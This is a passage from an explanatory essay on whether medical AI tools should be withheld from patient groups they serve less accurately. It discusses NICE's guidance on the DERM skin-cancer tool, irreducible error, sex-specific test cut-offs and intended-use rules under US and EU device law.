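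England now has a real version of the melanoma case. Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM) analyses photographs of suspicious skin lesions and picks out those that do not need an urgent appointment. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on new treatments, sets out the evidence it considered in its *Committee discussion*. In one study, DERM found 96.0% of cancers and dermatologists who saw the patients in person found 93.8%, but none of the participants had black skin. In another, DERM found 94.0% and dermatologists working from photographs found 97.0%, and only 1% of the participants had black skin.

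DERM's manufacturer reports that the tool missed no cancers in people with brown or black skin, but there were probably very few to find. The company's main data on cancer detection cover 27,747 lesions. If 6% were cancers, as is usual for urgent referrals, and 0.5% of those cancers were in Black or Asian patients, roughly the national share, those patients would have had about eight. A tool that finds only 69% of cancers would have a 5% chance of finding all eight.

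Withholding DERM from Black and Asian patients isn't clearly safer. According to the company, clinicians are also less accurate when they assess them, and these patients more often end up on routine waiting lists of up to 12 months. The company has an interest in saying so, but NICE agrees that skin cancer is harder to detect in black or brown skin and that late diagnosis has led to worse outcomes.

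NICE's *Recommendations* allow hospitals to use DERM for all skin colours for three years while the company gathers evidence and a healthcare professional reviews the results of people with black or brown skin. The company must confirm every year that the work is on schedule, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if it isn't. This arrangement comes close to setting the deadline that Vandersluis and Savulescu ask for.

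The review should catch more cancers, raising the share found from 95% to about 98%, according to an estimate cited by NICE. It also means more appointments, because reviewers at two hospital trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM recommended. Patients with darker skin will therefore probably get a safer but slower service.

### Is the benefit real, and does exclusion really do no harm?

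Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues replied to Goetz and colleagues in 2024 in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*. They object that accuracy measured during development is weak evidence that a tool helps anyone, including the favoured group. Models appear most accurate during development, so failure in some groups at that stage is a bad sign for the rest. They want developers to test models on live patients first without showing clinicians the results, then keep measuring outcomes after launch.

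This is a serious objection to the first step of the argument, because women lose nothing from a delay if the tool doesn't help them. The Welsh risk score described earlier was about as accurate as others of its kind, yet emergency admissions did not fall. Vandersluis and Savulescu partly concede this, noting that nobody has proved that DermAssist benefits light-skinned users. But the objection applies just as much to releasing a tool for everyone. It is a reason to demand better evidence before any release, but it doesn't show that a tool with proven benefits in one group should be withheld until it works for the others.

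Gallifant and colleagues add that selective deployment has indirect effects on equity that a simple count of benefits leaves out. *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (Feldblyum Le Blevennec, 2025) identifies one that threatens the second step. There may never be enough patients with a rare disease to build an accurate model, so these patients will always depend on human experts. If software takes over most cases, doctors may lose the skills these patients need. Exclusion would then make them worse off, even though their care had not formally changed. Feldblyum Le Blevennec concludes that using the software ethically requires preserving this expertise. How quickly such skills would fade is uncertain, and the risk would also exist if a tool were released for everyone but worked badly for these patients.

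### When more data will not close the gap

Selective deployment is meant to be temporary, but some gaps have causes that more data can't fix. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, divide a model's average squared error in a group into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the model's consistent deviation from the best possible prediction. Variance is the error that comes from training on one limited sample rather than another. Irreducible error is what would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect model, because the inputs don't contain enough information to determine the outcome.

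Two small groups could both have an error of 0.16, with different amounts of it due to having too few patients in the data. If that amount is 0.05 in one group, more patients from that group could remove much of it. If it is only 0.01 in the other, more patients would hardly help.

For some lung conditions, a chest X-ray model trained only on women still did worse in women than in men, perhaps because breast tissue obscures part of the image. A promise to include women once there are enough X-rays of them might therefore never be kept. Making the tool work as well for them would require a different scan or extra information.

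Errors in the recorded diagnoses are harder to detect. If doctors often miss a heart condition in women, a model trained on their diagnoses can look accurate for women when it isn't, like the cost score in the previous section. Random errors in one group's records can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. A developer could therefore release a tool for a group it harms and withhold it from one it would help. Better data can solve this problem. Petersen and colleagues cite a study that greatly reduced differences in performance between skin colours by retraining models on diagnoses confirmed by biopsy.

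Since some gaps are unavoidable, Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen argued in *NEJM AI* in January 2025 that developers should aim for the highest accuracy in each group instead of equal accuracy. Tan and Benos (2025), in *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*, reply that this assumes groups with clear boundaries. Broad labels such as "Asian" hide large differences, people belong to several groups at once, and recording race in more detail puts privacy at risk. Finer groups also leave little data in each. Dividing 10,000 patients by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 groups averaging 250 patients, or about five events per group if 2% of patients have the event.

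These are good reasons to distrust precise accuracy figures for small groups. They don't show that making a tool less accurate for one group would help another. Petersen and colleagues also reject levelling down.

### Using a different cut-off

Sometimes a hospital can keep the tool and change its cut-off for the group it serves badly. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) uses the example of a bowel cancer test that measures blood in the stool. Women tend to have less blood in their samples, so a single cut-off misses more of their cancers. Sweden refers women for further tests at 40 micrograms per gram and men at 80, which has made detection more equal but led to more colonoscopies that find nothing. Britain used 120 for both sexes when the paper was written.

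A lower cut-off for one group is recommended only when the tool is known to miss disease in that group, the follow-up test is fairly safe and a clinician checks the result. It corrects for scores that are merely too low, but mostly adds false alarms if the scores barely separate sick patients from healthy ones in that group.

### Restricting a tool through its intended use

A manufacturer can exclude a group of patients in a device's intended use, the official statement of what the device is for and whom it is for. In the United States, a company seeking clearance from the Food and Drug Administration on the grounds that its device resembles an existing one must describe the intended patients where appropriate. Selling the device for a very different group can require a new clearance. But federal law lets doctors use a legally sold device on other patients, so the statement restricts the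 seller more than the hospital. Some decision support isn't legally a device, including certain software that lets clinicians review the basis for its advice and doesn't analyse images, so a hospital has to set its own limits on those tools.

The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires instructions to specify the target patients and any reasons not to use the device. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would also require developers of high-risk medical software to use training data that adequately represent its intended population, and to report accuracy for specific groups where appropriate. The AI Act's requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They could encourage companies to collect better data, but they could also give companies an incentive to comply by narrowing the intended population, which worries Vandersluis and Savulescu.

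Restrictions can exclude some groups more than others without naming them. DERM isn't suitable for lesions on the palms or soles, which are more common among Black and Asian patients with skin lesions. Patients with lesions in these places usually go straight to a dermatologist, so the exclusion may do them little harm.

Withholding a tool from a named group is legally riskier. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn that discrimination law in many countries may favour releasing a tool for everyone or no one, even when that does more harm. NICE reminds hospitals that they must consider equality when they follow its guidance on DERM. Under the American anti-discrimination rule described in the previous section, a hospital must judge for itself whether it is worse to use a tool that makes more mistakes with Black patients or to withhold it from them.
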